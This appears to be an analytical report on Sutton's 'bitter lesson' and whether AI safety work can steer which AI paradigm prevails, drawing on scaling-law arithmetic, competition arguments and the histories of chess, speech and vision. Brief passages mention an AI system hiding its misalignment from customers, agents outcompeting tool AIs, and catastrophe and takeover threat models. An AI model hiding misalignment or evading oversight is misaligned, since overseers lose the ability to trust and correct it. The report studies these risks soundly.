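# The bitter lesson as a limit on deliberately choosing AI paradigms

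## Sutton's essay and the terms of the dispute

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The claim and its name come from Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. His web essay of about a thousand words, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), presents it as the biggest lesson of seventy years of AI research.

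If computation determines which AI methods win, it may be futile to favour one kind of advanced AI over another because it is safer. The dispute is over whether this conclusion holds, which depends on what Sutton claimed and on a few terms that both sides use loosely.

### What Sutton argued

Sutton's argument depends on a continuing exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. He presents this as a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A researcher planning a single project assumes that the available computation will stay roughly constant, in which case building in human knowledge of the problem is one of the only ways to do better. But Sutton says that massively more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, so a choice that made sense for the project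 turns out badly for the field.

Search and learning are two classes of technique that turn extra computation into better results. Search means trying many courses of action and keeping the best, so a faster machine can try more of them. Learning means adjusting a system using data or experience, such as games a program plays against itself. Sutton writes that the two "seem to scale arbitrarily". A method scales if its results keep improving as it uses more computation.

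Sutton rests the lesson on four historical observations, with chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as the examples:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it gives the researcher personal satisfaction.
3. In the long run progress on that route levels off, and the built-in knowledge even inhibits further progress.
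4. The breakthrough eventually arrives from the opposing approach, which scales computation through search and learning.

The bitterness is that of the losers, who had wanted the human-centred approach to win.

Sutton gives three reasons why built-in knowledge gets in the way rather than just contributing less and less. Time spent building in knowledge is time not spent on making better use of computation. Researchers grow attached to the approach they have invested in. And human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at using computation. He does not measure any of these effects. Only the third is a property of the methods themselves, while the first two depend on people and might be weaker in a field with more researchers or different incentives.

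Sutton ends the essay by arguing that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so AI researchers should stop building in their own ideas of space, objects or other agents. Instead, he says, they should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity.

### What Sutton left open

Sutton does not name a winning architecture in the essay. Search and learning are very broad categories that include chess engines, language models and robots that learn to walk by trial and error. He also gives no timetable for their victory beyond "the long run". His chess and Go examples are twenty years apart, which gives some sense of how long that can be.

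Sutton also writes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", although in practice they tend to. Nor is computation enough by itself. In his account of speech recognition, the hand-built methods lost once computation had become abundant and researchers had found a way to use it well.

In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton denied more bluntly that the lesson makes sophisticated algorithms unnecessary: "you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation." Sutton also called large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They made enormous scaling possible by learning from the internet, but the internet is finite, and Sutton expects dependence on it to hold them back eventually.

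Sutton is acting on that view. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that he had left Keen, the company of the programmer John Carmack, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Sutton objects that language models' internal numbers stop changing once training ends, so the models learn nothing lasting from what happens to them afterwards. He may be wrong about this, but one can evidently accept the bitter lesson in full and still bet against the current leading paradigm, so the lesson alone does not determine which paradigm will win.

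### The soft and hard readings

An investor told Sutton in the same interview that "bitter lesson" may be the phrase that comes up most in meetings, and a phrase used that widely gets applied beyond its original meaning. Rogers (2026) distinguishes two readings in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay for the blog post track of the machine learning conference ICLR. The soft reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all you need.

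The soft reading is a claim about the past, and someone can accept it and still think that the choice among scalable methods matters a great deal. The hard reading leaves almost no role for design. Rogers doubts that many researchers in natural language processing are seriously committed to the hard reading, since large models still have faults that nobody knows how to fix, such as failing to separate the instructions they should follow from the text they are merely processing. Sutton's own words fit the soft reading much better, because he asks for fancy algorithms and so does not think that scale is all you need.

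Rogers also questions the soft reading by asking whose knowledge it concerns. Sutton was writing about the knowledge of researchers, who code their understanding of chess into a chess program. A language model contains little of that knowledge, but a vast amount from the people who wrote, selected and cleaned its training text. A chess or Go program can generate new games of uniform quality without human effort, whereas a language model needs text that somebody has written. Rogers concludes that scaling has deepened the dependence on handcrafted knowledge. On this view, model-generated text does not remove the dependence, because the model that generated it learned from people.

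This is a good objection to citing language models as a clear win for computation over human knowledge. But Rogers says the dependence is unavoidable only where human knowledge is a large part of what a system models, as opposed to just physics or abstract logic. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, because a computer can often check an answer and a model can learn from its own attempts. In a 2025 podcast that Rogers quotes, Sutton treated the question as unsettled, calling it "an interesting question" whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson at all.

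### Paradigms, and what to do about them

In this report, a paradigm is a family of AI systems that share a basic architecture and way of training. Large language models trained on text and then by reinforcement learning are one paradigm. Two models from rival companies can both belong to it even if they differ in size, data and many engineering details. The kind of system Sutton wants to build, which would learn continually from its own experience, would belong to another paradigm.

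Alignment means giving AI systems the goals that people intend and keeping them to those goals. A paradigm is alignable if its systems are comparatively easy to understand, oversee and give intended goals. People disagree about how alignable the language-model paradigm is. 307th, a pseudonymous forum writer, considers the paradigm lucky because language models talk and absorb human knowledge and values long before they are capable enough to seize control, and people can question them during training. Another forum member replied that neural networks are unusually opaque, and that old-fashioned AI built from hand-written rules would be much easier to analyse. They can both be right, because "alignable" covers several properties, and a system that is easy to talk to may still have internal workings that are hard to understand.

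The hand-written systems that are easiest to inspect are the ones that will lose, according to Sutton's bitter lesson. Nate Soares drew this connection early, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Soares thought the fastest path to more powerful systems would probably remain one that sheds little light on how those systems work. If so, choosing a paradigm for safety conflicts with choosing one for speed.

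One option for a safety actor (any researcher, funder, laboratory or official who tries to make advanced AI safer) is steering, which means trying to influence which paradigm prevails. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues do this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes developing "Scientist AI", a system that does not pursue goals of its own, as an alternative to the general-purpose agents the leading companies are building.

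Adapting means preparing safety methods for whichever paradigm prevails. *The Sweet Lesson*, a forum essay, applies Sutton's reasoning to safety research and argues that solutions to AI safety should also improve with more computation. One of its examples is debate, in which two AI assistants argue a question before a judge. A longer and deeper debate should make the judge more confident that the answer is honest. The essay acknowledges that this works only if the procedure is safe in the limit it approaches as computation increases.

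The same project can count as steering or adapting, depending on how it is used. Scientist AI also appears in *The Sweet Lesson*, as a guardrail that estimates the risk of catastrophe more reliably the longer it runs. Using it to monitor someone else's agent is adapting, while using it to replace agents is steering. An argument against steering may therefore leave much of the same technical work unaffected.

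### Scaling laws

Sutton's essay contains no equations, but "scales best" needs one before anybody can test it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the computation, data or parameters used (parameters being the adjustable numbers inside a model). Researchers train a series of models of increasing size, record how well each does, and fit a curve through the results. Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, use a standard form for computation, which with the minus sign written out is

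L = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. C is the computation spent on training. E is the floor, the loss that no amount of computation would remove. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) notes that, for language models, people often identify E with the unpredictability of natural text. A sets the size of the part of the loss that computation can remove. The scaling exponent, a, sets how fast that part shrinks as C grows.

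Jha and colleagues fitted the formula to language models of roughly 50 million to 1.7 billion parameters and got an exponent of about 0.152. With that exponent, ten times the computation cuts the removable part of the loss by about 30 percent (10^(−0.152) ≈ 0.70). Cutting that part in half takes nearly a hundred times the computation. The returns diminish steeply but continue, and Sutton's argument requires only that they continue.

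The formula also shows that one design can beat another in two ways. If two designs share a floor, the one with the larger exponent eventually overtakes the other, however far behind it starts, and the multiple of its computation that the other needs to keep up then grows without limit. If the exponents are also equal and only A differs, the worse design needs a fixed multiple of the better one's computation to match it at every scale, and this multiple is called its compute penalty. With an exponent of 0.152, a design whose A is 10 percent larger has a penalty of about 1.9. A developer might accept a constant penalty of that size for the sake of safety, but a safer design with a smaller exponent would be harder to accept because its penalty would grow with scale.

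The exponent is hard to estimate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts published values for computation at around 0.05, which means that ten times the computation removes only about 11 percent of the reducible loss. On a single set of training runs, the same paper gets 0.044 when the formula has no floor and 0.065 when it has one. A bent curve fits those runs better still, with an exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that, for six models of one family, dropping the floor changes the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two. So a gap between the exponents of two designs means little if different teams fitted the curves in different ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem,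 because the slope can change between regimes, including just beyond the largest model anyone has trained.

### The argument and the replies

The strategic argument is that whichever method scales best will win regardless of what anyone prefers, so safety actors cannot choose the paradigm and should put their effort into adapting to the winner. One reply is that early work can affect which scalable method prevails, so it matters which ones people explore first. Another is that several designs may scale about equally well but differ in how alignable they are, which would leave safety actors a choice.

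## From the essay to a claim about safety strategy, premise by premise

Sutton's essay gives no advice about safety, and several steps lie between his lesson and the claim that safety actors cannot choose a paradigm. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The most scalable method wins.
2. Competition selects that method whatever anyone prefers.
3. Designs made for safety build in human structure, and so they scale worse.
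4. Therefore safety actors cannot choose the paradigm and should adapt to whichever one wins.

Sutton supports only premise 1, and in a weaker form, so the rest of the argument needs support from elsewhere. He wrote that general methods beat hand-built ones, not that a single most scalable method beats all the others. His essay does not discuss rivalry between companies or states. The human structure he warned against was researchers' knowledge of subjects like chess and speech, which is quite different from a requirement that a system write out its reasoning, for example.

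### Who holds which part

The advice to adapt is older than Sutton's essay. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that the largest share of alignment work should go to what he called prosaic AI. He meant systems that match human abilities without a qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, and he put the chance of people building them above 10 percent. Part of his evidence was close to the bitter lesson. He noted that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with lots of computation and data had done surprisingly well against approaches that required understanding how to think.

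But Christiano's case for working on prosaic AI did not depend on computation winning every time. Prosaic AI gives researchers a concrete kind of system to work on now. If powerful AI comes soon, it is more likely to be prosaic, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years. Other kinds of advanced AI would probably share many of the same techniques. He also argued that knowing the future system's design in advance would speed up alignment work by at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design, even if every possible design needed a completely different alignment method. With four equally likely designs, the limit is a factor of four.

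All of this is advice about where to work under uncertainty, not a claim that nobody could change the paradigm. Christiano thought AI researchers would probably need strong evidence that prosaic AI can't be aligned before they seriously moved to something else.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turns the worry about falling behind into two tests. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train the system without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted proposals to be competitive as well as aligned because a safe system that nobody uses has no effect on the world. The paper excludes several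 options, including finding a fundamentally different approach to AI and coordinating globally not to build it. It therefore assumes the current paradigm in order to compare proposals within it, and does not show that the paradigm is fixed.

Nate Soares invoked the bitter lesson by name in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, writing that the people at the forefront of the field had taken it to heart. He thought the understanding that would let people align a tangled network would also show them how to make it more capable, and probably sooner, so alignment would always lag behind capabilities. Rather than conclude that safety researchers should adapt, he wanted developers to stop entirely and humanity to find another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds onto computers.

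Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which rejects the current paradigm altogether. According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a critical forum essay, the book treats as doomed any alignment method based on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error. The book argues mainly by analogy with evolution, which optimised humans purely for reproductive fitness, yet humans invented condoms. The forum essay objects that training a model for a particular task is less like natural selection and more like selective breeding, where somebody picks the traits. In *The Problem*, MIRI says its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. By its own account, MIRI had earlier tried a form of steering.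 It thought deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) was not alignable, and it tried to find more alignable approaches, expecting to fail but considering the attempt worthwhile.

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion without mentioning Sutton. His *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) responds to people who say the danger is remote because language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever humans can. He argues that new paradigms proved useful in the past when the old ones stopped turning scale into results efficiently. In his view, language models have not reached that point, and until they do, the leading laboratories "won't risk pursuing" alternatives. If scaling does stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have, after which scaling continues.

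The people who advise adapting are therefore mostly not the people who cite Sutton. Christiano and Hubinger reach their positions without relying on him, and Soares treats the lesson as part of the case for stopping. *The Sweet Lesson* is the work that argues directly from Sutton to adapting, and it calls for safety methods that improve with computation.

### Hand-built knowledge can lose without a unique winner

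If hand-built knowledge always loses, some general method will win, but we can't infer which one. Sutton's history describes two classes of general method, search and learning, beating methods that relied on hand-built knowledge. It doesn't compare the thousands of possible designs within those classes.

One forum commenter gave a more careful version of the lesson than premise 1. If two methods are both good enough to attract attention, the one that makes better use of computation should outperform the other as computation grows. A cruder method that was never competitive with either does not win just because it is cruder. This version is a rule for comparing two serious candidates, and it gives little guidance when both use computation about equally well.

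Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, report that machine learning engineers often find the choice of architecture irrelevant as long as they use the right amount of computation, and that power laws appear across nearly all model types. People usually cite this pattern in favour of scale over clever design, but it also weakens the idea that only one architecture can win. If architecture hardly matters to performance, a safety actor could choose one for other reasons and lose little. Controlled comparisons of architectures can test how far the pattern holds.

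Scaling well also does not guarantee that a design will win. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that error falls as a power law in computation, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. They consider the weak hypothesis easy to test but uninteresting by itself, and the strong one unfalsifiable in its present form because it does not predict which abilities will appear or when. Customers and armies pay for abilities, so even a perfect ranking of designs by their scaling laws would leave some doubt about which design they would buy.

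### How long the long run is

Sutton's lesson is about the long run, whereas a safety actor cares most about the years in which the first dangerous systems appear. Whether this difference in timescale matters depends partly on how fast computation grows. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. The examples here assume fourfold growth and use illustrative penalties and exponents, not measured ones.

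Take first a safer design with a constant compute penalty k. Both designs get the same budget, which grows g-fold a year. The safer design reaches the rival's present level once the budget has grown k-fold, which takes

lag = ln k / ln g years.

With k = 3 and g = 4, the lag is 1.10/1.39 = 0.79 years, or about 9.5 months, however long the race goes on. If computation only doubled each year, the same threefold penalty would cause a lag of 19 months. Contrary to what one might guess from the slogan, the rapid growth that gives the bitter lesson its force also shortens the delay caused by a fixed safety penalty.

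The lag gives a rough version of Hubinger's test of training competitiveness. A team a year ahead of its rivals could absorb a 9.5-month lag and still lead, but a team three months ahead would need three times the money to stay in front.

A worse scaling exponent behaves differently. Suppose two designs perform equally at some amount of computation C0, and that beyond it their reducible error falls as C^(−0.050) and C^(−0.045). To match the better design at computation C, the worse one needs more computation by a factor of

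(C/C0)^(0.050/0.045 − 1) = (C/C0)^(1/9).

The design with the worse exponent needs about 2.2 times the computation of the better one at 1,000·C0 and 4.6 times at 1,000,000·C0, but its lag in time grows slowly. If both budgets grow at the same steady rate, it falls one month further behind for every nine months since the two were level. If budgets grow fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about five years, and the lag is then still under seven months. It takes a little over seven years for the lag to equal the one that the constant threefold penalty causes from the first day.

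If the decisive period is the next few years, needing three times the computation could easily be a more serious defect than scaling worse, even though the first sounds like an inconvenience and the second sounds fatal. A gap of 0.005 between the exponents is also smaller than the differences that come from fitting the same training runs with and without a floor, so developers might not know which design had the better exponent until well into the race.

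By the same arithmetic, the method with the better exponent can trail for years. Suppose that at C0 it needs three times the computation to match the incumbent. Its reducible error is then about 6 percent higher at equal budgets (3^0.050 ≈ 1.06), and the ratio shrinks only as (C/C0)^(−0.005). It catches up when computation has grown by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, which takes nearly eight years at fourfold annual growth. The most scalable method would be behind for that whole period, and would lose permanently if the systems that decide the outcome arrived in year five.

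Growth in computation may also slow before then. The forum commenter who restated premise 1 speculated that if computation levelled off, using more of it would be a less attractive source of progress, and larger gains might come from elsewhere. But levelling off would also have a drawback for safety, because under the lag formula, the time a less efficient design needs to catch up goes to infinity as g approaches 1.

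### What competition selects

The claim that preferences do not matter rests on an argument about competition. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made this argument in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. As an academic, he studied technological determinism, roughly the idea that technology follows its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices shape it. Critics of the idea used to say that a technology only opens a door. Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

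Dafoe's best example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. As he tells it, the regime gathered everyone who could make firearms in one place and paid them not to, until the country had lost the skill. This went on for roughly 200 years. Then in 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon, and within a few decades Japan had become an industrial power. Dafoe concludes that Japan did have a choice, but only as long as stronger countries left it alone.

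Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that Japan had the sea around it and that a state on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. Rival AI companies are more like the steppe state, because they hire from the same pool of people and sell to the same customers. Japan's two centuries are therefore less encouraging than they might seem to someone hoping to delay a dangerous technology by a few years.

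Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the most detailed account of how competition works against one safety-motivated design, the tool AI. A tool AI only answers questions and leaves people to decide what to do with the answers, while an agent AI takes actions itself. Many people have hoped to get the benefits of advanced AI from tools alone, and Bengio's Scientist AI is a recent related proposal. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools in two ways.

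The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a human takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed. As the AI gets faster, the human accounts for a larger share of the delay, and the reward for removing the human grows.

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also refrain from acting and serve as just a tool, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, the best agent should never be worse than the best tool. One critic replied that tools and agents will specialise instead of competing, because most of the intelligence comes from very large models trained to predict static data, and agents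 can be built on top of them. That is a fair description of how language models developed, but it does not make a tools-only plan workable. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that laboratories are trying to make their AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

This argument doesn't depend on how well different kinds of AI scale. A tool AI could scale as well as an agent and still lose out to it because it is slower to use. Premise 2 is therefore logically independent of Sutton's claim, which could be true even if competition were weak.

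The phrase "whatever anyone prefers" makes premise 2 too strong. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he insists that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Competition selects whatever its environment rewards, and laws, liability and treaties are part of that environment. The forum essay *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* says that even very uncompetitive safety schemes could be useful if lobbying kept more competitive but unsafe systems from being built, then adds, "But that too is hard." One group has drafted the full text of an international agreement to hold off superintelligence, including ways to find existing AI chips and bring them under monitoring.

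With a constant threefold penalty and fourfold growth, a rule that held everyone else back by ten months would be enough to keep the safer design level with its rivals. If the safer design had a worse exponent, the rule would have to hold rivals back by more each year, and the temptation to cheat would also grow.

Competition also rewards some safety even when no rules require it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that today's AI assistants are limited by how well developers can align them, because an assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product. People worried about AGI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He suggested that without them, the market might have produced it about two years later. He still thinks investment in safety is a good bet, especially in problems that the market would not solve in time, such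 as a system that hides its misalignment, which customers may not notice until it is too late.

Alexander's claim about the laboratories raises a different problem for the argument. If laboratories avoid new paradigms because they are risky, then competition favours the incumbent, which may not be the most scalable method. A company that has to ship a product this year may rationally pass over a design with a better exponent but a threefold handicap, as in the eight-year example. Premises 1 and 2 can then apply to different designs. Alexander's account also gives safety actors a role, because if scaling stalls, it will matter a good deal which proposals are available. That role depends on whether early exploration has lasting effects.

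### Whether safer designs must scale worse

Premise 3 is the only one that mentions safety, and it has the least support. It conflates the claim that safer designs contain more human structure with the claim that human structure is what makes a design scale badly.

A symbolic system represents knowledge with discrete symbols and explicit relations. It doesn't have to be hand-built, though many people treat the two terms as synonyms. Another forum commenter gave the example of an algorithm that takes in a vast amount of unstructured data and builds a giant probabilistic graphical model, a network of variables and the dependencies between them, to explain it. The result is symbolic in a reasonable sense, but nobody wrote the knowledge in by hand, and more data and computation should make it better. The commenter who had restated premise 1 replied that even a system with many handcrafted parts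 may be compatible with the lesson if those parts work well with more computation. Both agreed that symbolic methods and handcrafted knowledge often go together in practice.

Such a system might not be much easier to understand. A graphical model with a billion learned variables could be as baffling as a neural network of the same size. One forum writer argues that this is unavoidable because most of the world is complicated, so any system that models it must contain an enormous library of ad hoc rules. On this view, the expert systems of earlier AI, built from human experts' decisions, were already inscrutable in much the same way, and a legible design for general intelligence is an illusion. That would be worse for steering than premise 3, because there would be no transparent paradigm to choose, not even an uncompetitive one.

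The replies to that argument are partly convincing. Researchers have found tidy mathematical structure inside otherwise messy networks, for instance in how one network represents the days of the week. Engineers can also understand the main abstractions of a large program well enough to change it while ignoring much of the local detail. The pessimistic argument is strong against the hope of complete understanding, but much weaker against designs that aim at less, such as a system whose reasoning people can follow even though they cannot explain every number inside it.

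Some safer designs also have disadvantages unrelated to human knowledge. Tool AI lacks the ability to act, which puts it at a disadvantage if Gwern is right. Hubinger suggests that training an agent in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation might be expensive, because the features that make the environment safe also make it harder to simulate. Neither design builds a person's theory of the world into the machine, so Sutton's warning does not apply, though the disadvantages may be just as real.

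The bitter lesson therefore doesn't establish premise 3 as a general rule. Somebody has to establish it for each design by measuring how much the safety feature reduces performance and whether that reduction grows with scale.

### From "cannot choose" to "should adapt"

Even if all three premises held, getting from "cannot choose" to "should adapt" would also require that the winning paradigm can be aligned well enough for adapting to work. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this, so they can accept much of the argument about competition and still reject adapting. If they are right about gradient descent, preparing safety methods for the winning paradigm is mostly wasted effort, and the remaining option is to stop the race before any paradigm wins.

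Christiano said in 2016 that if aligning prosaic AI was infeasible, people would need to know early, because they could not quickly catch up on alignment later and would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. He did not think the evidence for infeasibility was strong, but he counted finding such evidence among the benefits of working on the problem.

Halting AI development has to overcome the same competition as steering it towards a safer paradigm, so anyone who believes that competition always overrides preferences should think a halt is hopeless too. Soares did not expect laboratories to slow down voluntarily, and he described the coordination needed as a great feat of civilisation. His position requires that governments can change what competition rewards. If they can, they might use that power to favour a safer paradigm instead of banning every paradigm.

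However, a halt on large training runs might be easier to verify than a rule about which kinds of system companies may train, even though companies would give up far more under a halt. Inspectors could check a halt by monitoring chips and electricity. To check that a company was training a permitted kind of system, they would need to see what the chips were computing, which companies guard closely.

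## What the histories of chess, speech, vision and language show

The premise that the most scalable method wins rests on a few episodes in AI's history. Sutton describes each one as a contest between built-in knowledge and computation. Someone deciding whether to steer the choice of paradigm or adapt to the outcome also needs to know whether several scalable methods were competing and, if so, why one won.

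### Chess and Go

Before 1997, most computer-chess researchers wanted programs that relied on human understanding of the game. That year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Its 480 custom chips examined about 200 million positions a second, and Sutton attributes the win to "massive, deep search".

The people who built Deep Blue gave chess knowledge more of the credit. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Feng-hsiung Hsu wrote that search speed seemed necessary but might not be enough. Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had played at grandmaster level in tournaments, but in a long match human grandmasters learn a computer's mistakes and exploit them. Hsu therefore treated chip speed as secondary. He set out to build in every evaluation term he could find in chess books, plus extra terms for each known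 weakness of chess computers. This was a change of mind. Hsu wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his original goals had been to see what happened if an older kind of chess machine ran a thousand times faster.

An evaluation function scores positions so that the search can compare where different lines of play lead. According to the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen, Deep Blue's evaluation function used roughly 8,000 features, many of them from expert analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file when a pawn blocked the file but might leave it by capturing. The designers thought this feature was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list the complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for the win, alongside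 the chips and the parallel search.

There was a rough test of how much the knowledge contributed. According to one listener's notes on a talk by Hsu, he slowed a single chip five- to tenfold, which removed much of its speed advantage, and the chip still beat commercial programs 10–0. This evidence is second-hand and covers only ten games, but it fits Nielsen's conclusion that Deep Blue was a hybrid of search and expert knowledge.

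A purer example of the bitter lesson came two decades later, when DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program built on AlphaZero's approach in 1997. That seems right, given how little computation was then available for self-play. Deep Blue's hybrid approach was the best method for the computation available, and a safety actor in 1997 who had prepared only for AlphaZero's approach would have been twenty years early.

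Go followed a similar course. Programmers spent years using human understanding of the game to avoid search, and Sutton judges that this work proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale and combined it with learning from self-play. Human knowledge was still a useful starting point for DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional in a match, which began by learning from records of human games. Its successors learned without those records and played better.

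### Stockfish, a small network and a lot of search

The later history of computer chess is a better test, because both leading programs used a lot of computation. Stockfish, an open-source program, used alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, and scored positions with a handcrafted evaluation. Leela Chess Zero followed AlphaZero in using a large neural network that had learned from self-play. The two programs were close in mid-2020. *A Chess Monsterpiece?* (Chess for All Ages, 2020) records that Stockfish had just won one of the two big engine competitions and Leela the other.

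On 6 August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a small neural network of their own. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they trained it on evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to moderate depth. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor because a typical chess move changes only part of its calculation. In 60,000 fast test games against the handcrafted evaluation, the network gained about 93 points of Elo, the standard rating scale for chess, which corresponds to winning 63 percent of the available points. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the new version examined only half as many positions a second. Its better evaluation of each position more than made up for the slower search.

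Breunig, in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, offers Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton's argument. Its neural network was hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best, yet Stockfish was soon beating Leela decisively, and it can run on a phone. According to *Stockfish (chess)*, it was still the strongest chess engine for ordinary processors in June 2026.

Breunig is right that the bigger network lost, which counts against the hard reading of the lesson. But the soft reading still holds, because within Stockfish a learned network replaced the handcrafted evaluation, which was built from people's knowledge of chess. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* describes an interim hybrid that used the network when material was fairly even and the old evaluation otherwise. Combining them this way added about 20 Elo. In 2023 the developers removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether.

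For the strategic argument, it matters more that no one could have used the bitter lesson in July 2020 to predict which program would pull ahead. Both approaches scaled. Leela combined a large network with relatively little search, Stockfish was about to combine a tiny network with an enormous amount of search, and Sutton's essay favours search and learning equally. The outcome depended on clever engineering that suited the hardware people already owned. Breunig says the Stockfish team took the idea from Leela, but the Stockfish release notes trace it to shogi programmers. If those programmers had been working on something else, Leela might have stayed level for years.

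This supports the reply that several designs can scale about equally well. It gives less reason to think people can deliberately choose among them, because the contest ended quickly once one program had the better technique, and everyone involved wanted only the strongest engine.

### Speech recognition

In the 1970s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a sequence of hidden states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. Sutton reports that the statistical methods won and then gradually took over all of natural language processing. Rogers cites a remark by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of the statistical approach, that his recogniser improved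 every time he fired a linguist.

The winning speech recognition method still contained some human design. Researchers chose to assume that speech passes through a series of discrete states, and used the data only to set the model's numerical values.

Hidden Markov models later lost to deep learning, which used even more computation and relied on even fewer assumptions. Sutton rightly counts this as another instance of the same lesson, but it also shows that a scalable method's lead can be temporary. Someone adapting to the winning paradigm in speech recognition in 1985 would have prepared for hidden Markov models, and much of the work specific to them would have been obsolete some 25 years later. Adapting requires forecasting which method will be ahead at the time that matters, and nothing in the history of speech recognition suggests that such forecasts are easy.

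Sutton doesn't mention any rival scalable methods in the 1970s. There may have been some that nobody had the computers to try.

### Computer vision

Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes. By the 2000s the leading methods used hand-designed descriptions of image patches, such as SIFT and HOG, which summarise the directions of the edges in each patch. The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph. Yousefi and Collins (2024) report in *Learning the Bitter Lesson* that the neural network AlexNet left the right answer out of its five best guesses 15.3 percent of the time, an error rate over ten percentage points lower than that of earlier models. They credit a huge labelled dataset and graphics processors, but also advances in network design.

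AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that builds in human knowledge about images. It applies the same small filter at every position, so it can learn to recognise a vertical edge once instead of separately for every part of the picture. For a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels, a layer that applies one three-by-three filter everywhere has nine adjustable weights. A layer of the same size with a separate weight for every pairing of pixel and output has about 2.5 billion (50,176 squared). Researchers could design the network to use fewer weights because they knew that moving an object within a picture doesn't change what the object is.

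Sutton acknowledges that modern vision systems still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", but no other built-in ideas about vision. He is right that these are few and general compared with SIFT. But convolution does not fit the pattern in which built-in knowledge helps briefly and then hinders progress. It helped deep learning win by making good use of the computation available. Vision transformers, a newer design, build in less. They cut an image into patches and learn most of the relations between them. Even if they eventually replace convolution completely, it will have been part of the winning paradigm for about a decade.

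Nielsen reports a similar observation from the physicist Kyle Cranmer, that some particle physics problems are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind added that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

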